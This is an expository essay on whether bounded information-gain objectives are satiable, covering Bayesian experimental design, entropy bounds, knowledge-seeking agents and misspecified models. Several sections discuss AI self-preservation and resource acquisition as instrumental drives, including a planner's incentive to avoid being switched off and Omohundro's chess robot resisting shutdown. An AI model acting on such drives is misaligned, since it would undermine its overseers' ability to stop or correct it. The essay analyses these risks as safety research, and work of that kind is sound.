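# Does a bound on total information gain make an experimental objective satiable?

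## What would it mean for an information-seeking objective to be satiable?

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics in which the experimenter calculates how much they can expect to learn from each possible experiment, then runs the one from which they expect to learn most. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, list successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. A computer program often chooses the experiments, and it is usually scored by how many bits of uncertainty they remove about a question its designers fixed beforehand.

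An objective is *satiable* if a program pursuing it can reach a point where more laboratory time, computing power or money would add nothing to its score. Whether information gain is satiable matters to people who worry about what very capable AI systems would do to get resources. A program that starts with three bits of uncertainty about a fixed question can remove at most three bits in expectation, whereas a program scored on the number of paperclips it makes has no such limit. Whether the first program's objective is satiable depends on the difference between having a maximum score and reaching a point where more resources would no longer raise the score.

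### One bit about a drug

Suppose a new drug reduces inflammation, and a laboratory thinks it does so by blocking either enzyme A or enzyme B. These two explanations make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of possible explanations that the experiments should decide between. The laboratory has no reason to favour either, so its *prior*, the probabilities it gives the hypotheses before seeing any data, is one half each.

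*Entropy* measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is the negative sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit, eight have three bits, and a single certain hypothesis has zero. Two hypotheses with probabilities of 90% and 10% have 0.47 bits.

The laboratory can grow cells that lack enzyme A and add the drug. If the drug works through A, it should do nothing in these cells. But the test is imperfect. Suppose it shows no effect nine times in ten if the target is A, and one time in ten if the target is B. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the data, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of the products. For the result "no effect", the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the posterior is 0.9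 for A and 0.1 for B, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The opposite result swaps the two probabilities and reduces the entropy by the same amount. The average gain over the possible results is the test's *expected information gain*, which the laboratory can calculate before it runs the test. Here it is 0.53 bits.

Data reduce entropy on average, though not for every result (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*). If a second run contradicts the first, the odds go back to even and the laboratory loses the 0.53 bits it had gained. The expected gain is zero only when the result is independent of the thing in question (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), so information gain is always relative to a particular question. The laboratory could measure the growth rate of its cells to six decimal places and learn nothing about which hypothesis is true, if both predict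 the same growth rate.

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the British statistician Dennis Lindley derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) do in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. In the version that *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* attributes to Lindley, the score is the information in the final posterior, which is the negative of the posterior's entropy. This differs from the gain only by the entropy of the prior, a constant, so both versions rank experiments in the same order.

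In 1979, José Bernardo made Lindley's measure the goal of a decision-maker by treating inference itself as a decision, in which a scientist reports a set of probabilities and receives a score. As Huan and colleagues explain, Bernardo wanted a score that makes honest reporting the best policy and depends only on the probability given to the truth. These requirements lead to a logarithmic score, whose expected value is Lindley's measure. Information gain can therefore serve as a utility function, the quantity that a rational agent maximises, and it makes sense to ask what such an agent would do to get more of it.

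Huan and colleagues note that choosing between rival models in this way assumes that the true model is among them. If the drug blocks a third enzyme, the hypothesis space is *misspecified*, and the laboratory may become very sure of something false while its score goes up.

### From one experiment to a campaign

A single test leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the laboratory will probably repeat it. If the errors in different runs are independent, the expected total after one to five runs is 0.53, 0.74, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96 bits. The total cannot pass one bit, because the remaining uncertainty cannot drop below zero. A *campaign* is a sequence of experiments planned and scored together, and the objective under study is its expected *total information gain*. Rainforth and colleagues show that this expected total equals the sum of the expected gains from each step.

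Many planners pick the best next experiment each time. Statisticians call them greedy, or myopic, because they choose each experiment "as if it was the last one", as *PASOA* (2024), a paper on sequential design, puts it. Greedy planners ignore how one experiment can change what can be learned from later ones, so their choices may not be the best overall.

In the drug case, a greedy planner can gain less information than one that scores the campaign as a whole. Suppose the laboratory has two days. On the first day it can either run the imperfect test or breed a better cell line, which yields no data but makes a perfectly reliable test possible on the second. The greedy planner runs the imperfect test because it yields an expected 0.53 bits that day, while breeding yields none. It runs the same test again the next day, for an expected total of 0.74 bits. A planner that scores the whole campaign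 breeds the cells first and ends with a full bit.

The cell line is a *resource*, meaning anything that makes further or better experiments possible, such as instruments, money, computing power, laboratory time, or the planner's own continued operation. If only the imperfect test is available and someone plans to switch the planner off after the first day, the greedy planner's calculation does not change, but the campaign planner's expected total drops from 0.74 to 0.53 bits. A plan that kept the second day would score 0.21 bits higher. In this sense, the campaign planner has an *instrumental incentive* to stay on, even without a survival instinct or a desire for power. An instrumental incentive is a reason to protect something because it helps with the objective, although the objective itself gives it no value.

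A greedy planner may still pick the most resource-intensive test available if that test is the most informative, but it has no reason to accept less information now to gain resources for later experiments. A campaign planner has that incentive, but it can act on it only if acquiring resources is among its possible actions. In the standard formulation that Huan and colleagues present, the number of experiments is known and fixed, so no design can earn an extra one. Their formulation does allow conditions to carry over from one experiment to the next, such as the position of a moving sensor platform, and a planner that looks ahead will move the platform with later measurements in mind.

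Campaign scoring is used in published work. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a neural network selects each experiment, and the objective is the cumulative information gain over the sequence, so that the network accounts for the long-term effects of its choices.

### Bounded, attained, satiable

Let V(x) be the best expected score a planner can reach with an amount x of resources. V never falls as x grows, because the planner can leave spare resources unused. Three claims about V are easy to confuse.

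- The objective is *bounded* if some finite number B exists such that V(x) never exceeds B, however large x is.
- It *attains* its bound if V(x) equals B at some finite x.
- It is *satiable* if, beyond some finite x, V stops rising. More resources then add nothing.

The function V(x) = 1 − e^(−x) is bounded but never satiated, because it always stays below 1 and keeps increasing with x. It is 0.63 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5, and 0.99995 at x = 10. The imperfect drug test behaves the same way if more resources allow more runs. Each further run brings the expected total information gain closer to one bit, but no finite number of runs reaches it.

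With the reliable test, one run settles the same question. V reaches one bit and stays there, so giving the laboratory a hundred more cell lines would not change the score. Here the objective is bounded, reaches its bound and is satiable.

Satiation can also come early. Suppose the imperfect test's errors come from a contaminated batch of cells, the only batch available, so every repeat gives the same answer as the first run. The first run then provides 0.53 bits and later runs provide none, so V is flat from then on, far below the ceiling of one bit. The planner is still uncertain, but more resources of the available kind would not help it.

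So an objective that attains its bound is satiable, and a satiable objective is bounded, but neither converse holds. In the drug example, all three versions of the laboratory had the same hypotheses, prior and ceiling, and differed only in the experiments available. Whether an objective is satiable therefore depends on the means available to pursue it as well as on the objective itself, so knowing that information gain is bounded is not enough to tell which kind of laboratory the planner is in.

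### Why a ceiling looks like a remedy

The best-known early statement of the concern about resources is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). In it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His stock example is a robot that only plays chess. According to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, such a robot would resist being shut down, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would try to copy itself onto other machines. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, and chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

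Omohundro later reduced the resource argument to one conditional sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), published on his website, Self-Aware Systems. If the goal is good chess, and "having more resources helps you play better chess", then the system should try to get more resources. The argument depends on resources helping with the goal. They also help with learning, so the argument covers an experiment planner, as the two-day laboratory showed on a small scale. Finding out how a drug works seems innocuous, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) holds that even innocuous-seeming goals can lead an AI agent to self-preservation and power-seeking as subgoals.

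Bengio and colleagues also list precautions, one of which is to make sure that a system can only plan over a short horizon. A greedy planner meets that condition but chooses worse experiments. Rainforth and colleagues report that policies trained on the whole campaign have brought significant improvements over greedy ones. A ceiling on the score would be a more attractive remedy, since the objective seems to come with one already. It also seems to undercut the middle clause of Omohundro's sentence, because once the planner has its one bit about the drug, more resources no longer help it to learn.

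On one view, a bound on total information gain is enough to make an objective satiable. A planner that already expects to gain 0.96 of the single bit available can gain at most 0.04 bits more, whatever it acquires, whereas a paperclip maker with twice the steel can make twice as many paperclips. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an exception that supports this view. If an agent has a penalty on its impact, and all its goals can be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, it would probably take only the minimum it needs. A finite question about a drug looks like a goal of that sort.

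The contrary view is that a ceiling shrinks the rewards for further resources without ever removing them. The same article describes a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. Its score is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but for a plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 there is another that reaches 0.9999 by using one more star. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a similar case for pure inquiry, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, consumes the Earth to build the computers it needs. Whether the conjecture is true is a yes-or-no question, so the answer provides at most one bit of information. Arbital's condition for a goal that implies using every available joule is that for each plan there is a better plan that uses one joule more. A bounded objective can meet this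 condition. For example, 1 − e^(−x) always increases with x but never exceeds 1.

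## Why can total information gain not exceed the prior entropy?

The drug laboratory cannot gain more than one bit because its remaining uncertainty cannot drop below zero. The same reasoning applies to any fixed list of hypotheses and any sequence of experiments.

### The proof

Let Θ stand for the true hypothesis, which the laboratory does not know, and X for the result of an experiment it has not yet run. The prior entropy is H(Θ). Each possible result would leave the laboratory with some posterior entropy. The average of these entropies, weighted by the probability the laboratory gives each result, is the expected remaining uncertainty, H(Θ | X). So the expected information gain is

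I(Θ; X) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | X).

Information theorists call I(Θ; X) the *mutual information* between Θ and X. It is never negative, and it comes out the same with the two variables swapped:

I(Θ; X) = H(X) − H(X | Θ).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the result, and H(X | Θ) is the uncertainty that noise would leave even for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Before the first drug test, "effect" and "no effect" are equally likely, so H(X) is one bit. Someone who knew the target would still face 90–10 odds on the result, so H(X | Θ) is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, which matches the figure calculated from the posterior. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives this identity for an agent that explores an unknown environment.

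Now let H₀ be the prior entropy and H₁, H₂, … the entropy after one experiment, two experiments and so on. The total gain over n experiments is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

When we sum the gains, every term in the middle cancels. After we take expectations, the expected gains add up to the prior entropy minus the expected remaining entropy. This is the *chain rule* for mutual information. It holds even if the experiments differ and the planner chooses each one based on earlier results.

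Hₙ cannot be negative, because entropy is a sum of terms −p log₂ p, one for each hypothesis, and each term is at least zero when the probability p lies between 0 and 1. The expected total is therefore at most H₀, for any number of experiments and any way of choosing them.

The bound also limits how many experiments can have a large expected gain. On a one-bit question, at most ten experiments can each have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more, as calculated before the first experiment, even if the laboratory runs thousands. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use the bound in this way to limit how much an agent will explore.

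### A test that is right nine times in ten

The table shows the drug laboratory repeating its imperfect test, with errors that are independent between runs. The last column gives the remaining entropy in the luckiest case, where every run points to the same enzyme.

| Tests run | Expected remaining uncertainty (bits) | Expected total gain (bits) | Remaining if all runs agree (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
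| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.742 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.862 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.0000006 |

For the second row, two runs agree with probability 0.82 (0.81 that both are right plus 0.01 that both are wrong). The posterior odds are then 81 to 1 and the entropy is 0.095 bits. The runs disagree with probability 0.18, and the entropy is then back at one bit. The average entropy is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits.

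The remaining uncertainty never reaches zero, because no result of this test can rule out either hypothesis. Every result is possible under both, and each one multiplies the odds by nine in favor of one or the other. After eight runs in agreement, the odds are about 43 million to one, which is still finite.

The lucky campaigns contribute almost nothing to the average remaining uncertainty, though. After eight tests, that average is 0.008 bits, and more than half of it comes from campaigns that split four to four. These have a probability of less than half a percent, but each leaves the laboratory as uncertain as it was at the start. In long campaigns, a further test removes on average roughly two fifths of the remaining uncertainty, so some always remains.

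### The gain a planner expects and the gain it gets

A single result can raise the laboratory's uncertainty, as when a second run contradicts the first, and this can happen even late in a campaign. Suppose earlier work has made the laboratory 99% sure of enzyme A, which leaves 0.081 bits of entropy. It runs the test once more and the result points to B. The probability of A falls to about 92% and the entropy rises to 0.414 bits, so the realised gain is −0.333 bits. Before the run, the laboratory gave this result a probability of 11%. A result pointing to A would have lowered the entropy to 0.013 bits. Averaging the gains from the two results, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected gain of 0.025 bits.

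*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes the same effect in AI systems that look things up as they reason, where a misleading source can make the realised gain negative.

Sun and colleagues, like many others, measure realised gain by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the posterior from the prior, instead of by the fall in entropy. If p is a hypothesis's prior probability and q its posterior, the divergence is the sum of q log₂(q/p) over all hypotheses. It measures how far the beliefs have moved in any direction, so it is never negative. For the surprising result above, the gain is −0.333 bits by the fall in entropy and +0.153 bits by the divergence. Averaged over the two possible results, both measures give 0.025 bits, so the proof applies to both measures.

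The fall in entropy can't exceed the prior entropy in any single campaign, because the final entropy can't be negative, but the divergence can. If the true target is B and the laboratory eventually becomes certain of it, the divergence from the 99–1 prior is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, about eighty times the prior entropy. The bound on the expected gain still holds because the laboratory gives such a campaign a probability of only 1%. The other 99% end with a divergence of 0.014 bits, so the average is again 0.081 bits, the prior entropy.

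One-step divergences also don't add up to the total divergence from the original prior, except in expectation. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that estimates the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 random samples. The sum of its one-step divergences rose steadily, but the divergence between its current beliefs and its original prior went up and down and ended far from that sum, because some samples pulled the beliefs back towards the prior. They conclude that a planner can treat information gain as an additive reward only when it is looking ahead.

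Before the contradictory result, the laboratory could expect to learn at most another 0.081 bits, and afterwards it can expect up to 0.414. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that there is no bound on how much the value of an information-seeking policy can change in one step. A planner with almost nothing left to learn can therefore, after one odd result, have a stronger reason to secure laboratory time than before. It cannot expect this to happen on average, since that would contradict the proof.

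### What the proof takes for granted

The last step, that entropy is never negative, holds only for *discrete* hypotheses, meaning ones that can be listed. If the unknown can take any value in a range, as the exact bias of a coin can, the entropy can be negative, and Sun and colleagues show that the expected gain from tossing the coin grows without limit. The list must also stay fixed, because adding a hypothesis partway through can raise the entropy without any experiment.

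The inequality limits total information gain only if the prior entropy is finite. This is always true for a finite list of hypotheses, because a prior over N hypotheses has an entropy of at most log₂ N bits. For an infinite list, it depends on the prior. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give an entropy of exactly two bits, but some other priors have infinite entropy.

Every average in the proof uses the planner's own probabilities. An outsider who already knew that the drug blocks B would weight the results differently and, measuring by divergence, could predict a total far above the prior entropy. Because only the planner's probabilities matter, the bound holds even if the truth is not among the planner's hypotheses. Sun and colleagues point out that the agent's predictions need not match the environment's real behavior. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, does assume that the true environment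 is among the agent's hypotheses, which affects whether its beliefs end up correct but not the bound. A planner with a misspecified hypothesis space therefore also runs out of expected gain.

The middle terms cancel only if two more conditions hold. First, the unknown must not change. Sun and colleagues assume that it depends only on the environment, and that taking an action without seeing its result teaches the agent nothing. If the cells could mutate between runs and change the answer, new uncertainty would enter between experiments. Second, the planner must remember what it has learned. A laboratory that lost its records every night would start each day with one bit of uncertainty and gain another 0.531 bits by evening. After ten days its gains would total 5.3 bits, even though the question had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

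### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Some theorists have designed agents whose only purpose is to learn. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and acts to maximise the reward it expects. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because its rewards have to come from some teacher. He replaced the rewards with the single aim of exploring the world completely and optimally.

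A *knowledge-seeking agent* is a Bayesian agent of this kind. Its utility depends only on what it learns about its environment. Aslanides finds this attractive because "knowledge" is objective once the hypotheses and the prior are fixed, and because the agent never has to choose between exploring and using what it already knows.

There are two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent, and the prior entropy bounds the objective of only the second. The *entropy-seeking* agent, which Orseau introduced, prefers observations it cannot predict. It averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, and scores an observation by −log₂ of the probability this average gave it, so rare events score highly. The *information-seeking* agent, from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), maximizes its expected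 information gain about the world.

The entropy-seeker maximises H(X), its total uncertainty about what it will see. The information-seeker maximises mutual information, which by the second formula is H(X) − H(X | Θ) and so excludes the uncertainty due to noise. Leike notes that the two agents have the same objective in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, because there is no noise.

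When observations are noisy, an agent that seeks entropy behaves differently from one that seeks information gain. Suppose the drug laboratory also has a random-number generator with eight equally likely outputs. Each observation of the generator has three bits of entropy, and the drug test has at most one, so the entropy-seeker watches the generator. It learns nothing about the drug, and it never stops watching, because the next number is always as unpredictable as the last. Aslanides compares such agents to someone endlessly fascinated by a detuned television, and his simulated entropy-seekers did get stuck in this way.

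Even without a generator, the entropy-seeker's score has no ceiling, because each run of the drug test has 0.469 bits of noise even after the question is nearly settled. A hundred runs add about 47.9 bits to the entropy-seeker's score, one bit about the drug and 46.9 bits of noise, but just under one bit to the information-seeker's. Only the information-seeker's score is bounded, even if both agents have the same two hypotheses and the same prior. Whether an agent that "wants to learn" has a bounded score therefore depends on which formula its designers chose.

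The information-seeker ignores noise because its objective values only observations that the hypotheses predict differently. Aslanides derives this objective from the expected fall in entropy and gets a weighted average of divergences. Each divergence measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the observations than the agent's averaged prediction does. All hypotheses about the drug make the same prediction about the random-number generator, so the averaged prediction is identical to each of them, every divergence is zero, and the value of watching is zero. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the same objective as the mutual information between the agent's future observations and the parameters that describe its environment.

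Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trap offers nothing more to learn, so by entering one the agent would give up all the information it could still gain. For the same reason, it would count being switched off as a loss, but never one greater than its remaining entropy.

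Aslanides writes that the agent "won't be satisfied until entropy is minimal", meaning that it is certain of the truth and has zero entropy. He adds that this cannot happen in the most general environments, because the agent cannot tell some hypotheses apart by anything it will see. His example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green now and will turn blue after next Tuesday.

These definitions normally give the agent a finite lifetime or *horizon*, a step m after which nothing counts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both agents by the entropy or information they receive up to and including step m. If m is fixed at 100, an instrument that arrives at step 101 is worthless to the agent. But m can also depend on the current step. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead never reaches its last step and always has some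 reason to prepare for the next ten.

If m is infinite, the totals may not converge. Leike suggests that the designer either discount later steps, so that they count for less and less, or choose a prior with finite entropy, which works only for the information-seeker. The second remedy works because of the bound proved above, and the hundred drug tests show why it doesn't help the entropy-seeker.

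A finite lifetime also limits total information gain, and this limit is easy to confuse with the prior entropy. An experiment with k possible results yields at most log₂ k bits, so m such experiments yield at most m log₂ k. Settling a question with 100 bits of prior entropy therefore takes at least 100 yes-or-no experiments. An agent that can run only 20 of them can gain at most 20 bits. Another 20 experiments would double that limit, but no additional resources would change the prior entropy.

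## When is there no finite bound?

The drug question contains one bit because the laboratory is choosing between two enzymes and the answer doesn't change. Many scientific questions don't meet these conditions, and their total information gain can have no finite bound even if nobody adds a hypothesis partway through the campaign.

### Measuring a quantity

Suppose the laboratory now wants to know how strongly the drug binds to enzyme A. The answer could be any number in a range. The laboratory's prior is a bell curve (a *Gaussian* distribution) with standard deviation σ, and each measurement has a random Gaussian error with the same standard deviation. After n independent measurements, Bayes' rule gives another bell curve, with variance σ²/(1 + n). The entropy of a bell curve is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, so n measurements yield

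½ log₂(1 + n) bits.

Three tests therefore yield one bit, 15 yield two and 255 yield four. Each further bit halves the standard deviation and takes about four times as many tests, so ten bits take 1,048,575 tests. The hundredth test adds only 0.007 bits, but the gain from the nth test is roughly proportional to 1/n, and a sum of such terms eventually exceeds any finite bound.

The last step of the proof fails here because entropy can be negative. A bell curve has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24, and whether a curve is that narrow depends on the units. The information gain doesn't depend on the units, because it is a difference between two entropies, but entropy no longer has a minimum of zero to limit the gain.

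A more precise instrument can provide the same information as more tests. A single measurement with one sixteenth of the usual error yields just over four bits, as much as 256 ordinary tests.

The same slow growth appears in much more general settings. Many statistical models have some number d of unknown parameters. For such models, *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) compares the true distribution of n observations with the distribution a Bayesian would predict by averaging over the prior. For large n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions is approximately (d/2) log n plus a constant. The average of this divergence over the prior is the expected total information gain about the parameters, which therefore also grows as (d/2) log n. With ten parameters, quadrupling the data adds about ten bits.

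Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, derived the same law in a different way. They considered noisy points on a curve that is a weighted sum of K known shapes with unknown weights. The information from N points grows as (K/2) log₂ N, whatever the shapes. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, extended Clarke and Barron's analysis to data that depend on earlier data and whose statistics vary over time, with only mild technical assumptions.

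Total information gain can grow faster if no finite number of parameters can describe what the laboratory wants to learn, for example if it wants to know the drug's whole dose–response curve and assumes only that the curve is smooth. Bialek and colleagues associate such problems with information that grows as a power of the amount of data. If the power is one half, four times as much data doubles the total. The gain per observation still falls towards zero in their analysis, which they call a law of diminishing returns.

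### How rounding restores the ceiling

Designers don't need unlimited precision in a binding strength, so they could score the planner only on the value rounded to the nearest tenth of σ. The possible answers then form a list, and the prior over them has an entropy of about 5.4 bits. The proof applies again, so no campaign can be expected to yield more than 5.4 bits.

Rounding makes the objective bounded but not satiable. The planner approaches this ceiling slowly because the true value may lie close to the boundary between two rounded answers, and telling which side it is on then takes a very large number of tests. The expected remaining uncertainty is about 0.26 bits after 10,000 tests and about 0.13 bits after 40,000. Halving it takes four times as many tests, whereas in the two-enzyme question each further test removed roughly two fifths of what was left.

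Unlike rounding the score, using an imprecise instrument doesn't change what the planner is trying to learn. It only limits what the planner can learn with its present equipment. Suppose every reading from one machine shares the same unknown calibration error, with a standard deviation of σ/16. Repeating the measurement cannot average that error away, so the total information gain from this machine is limited to just over four bits. A better-calibrated machine would raise the limit.

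### Infinite lists of hypotheses

With infinitely many hypotheses, total information gain can still have a finite bound, as it does under the prior 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but some priors give no finite bound. One such prior divides the hypotheses into blocks, where block k has 2 to the power 2ᵏ members, so the first three blocks have 4, 16 and 256. Block k has a total probability of 1/2ᵏ, shared equally among its members, and the probabilities of all the blocks add up to one.

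The truth lies in block k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and identifying it within that block takes 2ᵏ bits, so each block contributes one bit to the prior entropy. Identifying the block adds two bits on average to the total. Since there are infinitely many blocks, the entropy is infinite.

Suppose the laboratory can answer any yes-or-no question about the truth without error. It can ask whether the truth is in block 1, then block 2, and so on. Once it finds the right block, k, it can identify the member with 2ᵏ more questions. Half of all campaigns end after three questions, and every campaign ends eventually. Yet the expected total information gain has no finite bound, because rare campaigns are long enough to raise the average without limit. Once the laboratory knows the block, as it eventually will, the remaining uncertainty is finite, so the planner then has a finite bound.

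Infinite entropy also arises in the theory of general-purpose learners. Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior* covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. In the version that Leike and Hutter use for their knowledge-seeking agents, a hypothesis has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weights of complicated hypotheses fall too slowly for the entropy to be finite.

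A program can describe a member of block k by giving the number k, which takes about k bits, then the member's position in the block, which takes 2ᵏ bits, plus a fixed overhead of c bits. Each member therefore has a weight of at least 2 to the power −(2ᵏ + k + c). Multiplying this minimum weight by the number of members and by the bits needed to describe each one shows that block k contributes at least 2⁻ᶜ bits to the entropy. A hypothesis with more than the minimum weight contributes more, as long as its weight is below about 0.37, which is true of all but at most two hypotheses. The overhead c is the same for every block, so the sum over all blocks is infinite.

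Orseau and colleagues designed their information-seeking agent for any countable list of environments and any prior, but paid special attention to the list of all computable environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. If the agent used Solomonoff's weights unchanged, its total information gain would have no finite bound unless its lifetime were finite.

Other proofs need the entropy itself to be finite. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* describes an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of one. The paper proves that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, so the agent relies on the mentor less and less. The bound is a constant times the prior entropy, divided by the prior probability of the truth. If the entropy were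 infinite, the proof would put no limit on exploration, so the paper requires a finite-entropy prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the same reasoning to explain why the agent BayesExp explores less and less often. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold.

A designer can get a finite entropy by squaring Solomonoff's weights, so that a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe gets 2⁻²ᴷ instead of 2⁻ᴷ. The drawback is a stronger bias against complicated truths. A 20-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million before squaring and one in a trillion after.

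### A truth that changes

In the example of the two enzymes and the perfectly reliable test, total information gain has no finite bound if the cells mutate so that each night there is a 10% chance that the drug's target switches from one enzyme to the other. The first test yields one bit. By the next morning the laboratory is only 90% sure of the target, so testing again yields 0.469 bits, and the same happens every day. The total is about 47 bits after 100 days and grows by about another 47 over the next 100, although the laboratory's uncertainty about the current target never exceeds one bit.

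The proof still holds if the unknown is the target's whole history. The history over 100 days has a prior entropy of 47 bits, and the laboratory learns all of it. But each extra day raises the bound by 0.469 bits. A planner scored this way therefore keeps gaining at a constant rate for as long as it operates, as a paperclip maker does, whereas the planner that measures binding strength gains less from each successive test.

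The same can happen with the random-number generator that the information-seeking agent ignored. If the designers include the generator's changing internal state among the things the agent should learn, each look at its output yields three more bits, and the agent has the same reason to keep watching as the entropy-seeking one.

Bialek and colleagues simulated a physical case in which the truth changes. They generated chains of one billion spins, which are like tiny magnets that point either up or down. A number called the coupling sets how strongly neighbouring spins align. In one chain the coupling was fixed. In another they drew a new coupling at random every 400,000 spins, so that an observer had something new to learn in each stretch. Under the logarithmic law, one unknown coupling that held for all billion spins would yield about 15 bits, while 2,500 different couplings would yield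 about nine bits each, or more than 20,000 in total.

Their paper also suggests a way to restore a finite bound. They define *predictive information* as the information that past observations provide about future ones. If the next state of a process depends only on its present state, the predictive information can't exceed the entropy of a single state. For the switching enzyme it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, however many years of records the laboratory keeps, because old records don't improve a prediction of tomorrow's result once today's is known. Scoring a planner on the predictive information in its records would therefore bound its objective here. If the process also had an unknown parameter, such as the switching rate, the objective would be unbounded, because predictive information about a parameter grows logarithmically with the length of the record.

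### A list without the truth

The mentor paper's bound on exploration has the prior probability of the truth in its denominator, so it is not finite if that probability is zero. The planner's expected gain is still bounded, but the sum of its realised gains may not be.

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail triples the odds in favour of 25%. The logarithm of the odds is equally likely to rise or fall by 1.58 bits at each toss, so it follows a *random walk*. Such a walk eventually goes as far as you like in either direction, and it returns to its starting point infinitely often. When heads are four ahead, the agent is 98.8% sure that the coin favours heads. Later it will be back at even odds, and later still it will be 98.8% sure that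 the coin favours tails.

The fall in entropy since the first toss never exceeds one bit, but the sum of the divergences from one toss to the next grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. The sum averages about 62 bits after 10,000 tosses and about 630 after a million. At every point in the campaign, the agent expects to gain at most one more bit.

An agent whose hypotheses include the true one rarely goes through such swings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. If a hypothesis that starts at 50% is true, the chance that it ever falls below 5% is therefore at most 10%. With the fair coin, each hypothesis falls below 5% again and again.

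Statisticians have known about this failure for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never settles within that set. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates the same failure with a fair coin and two equally wrong models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that an agent that allows only probabilities of 20% or 80% may become strongly convinced of one when both are equally bad.

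The agent cannot foresee any of this, because a Bayesian agent whose prior excludes the truth still gives zero probability to data that would stop it from converging on the truth (*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, 2010).

The fair coin is a special case, because the two hypotheses are exactly equally wrong. Usually one is closer to the truth, and the agent's beliefs converge on it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which a signal's two possible values occur with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The agent considers only hypothesis A, which gives them probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and hypothesis B, which gives each 1/2. The divergence of the truth from A is 0.070 bits and from B it is 0.082, so the agent's beliefs converge on A and its information gains shrink toward zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional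 Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior also concentrates near the closest available hypotheses in much larger hypothesis spaces.

The total is still large when the two hypotheses fit almost equally well. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the agent eventually settles on 75%, but by then its information gains add up to about 40 bits on average, even though the question has only one bit of entropy.

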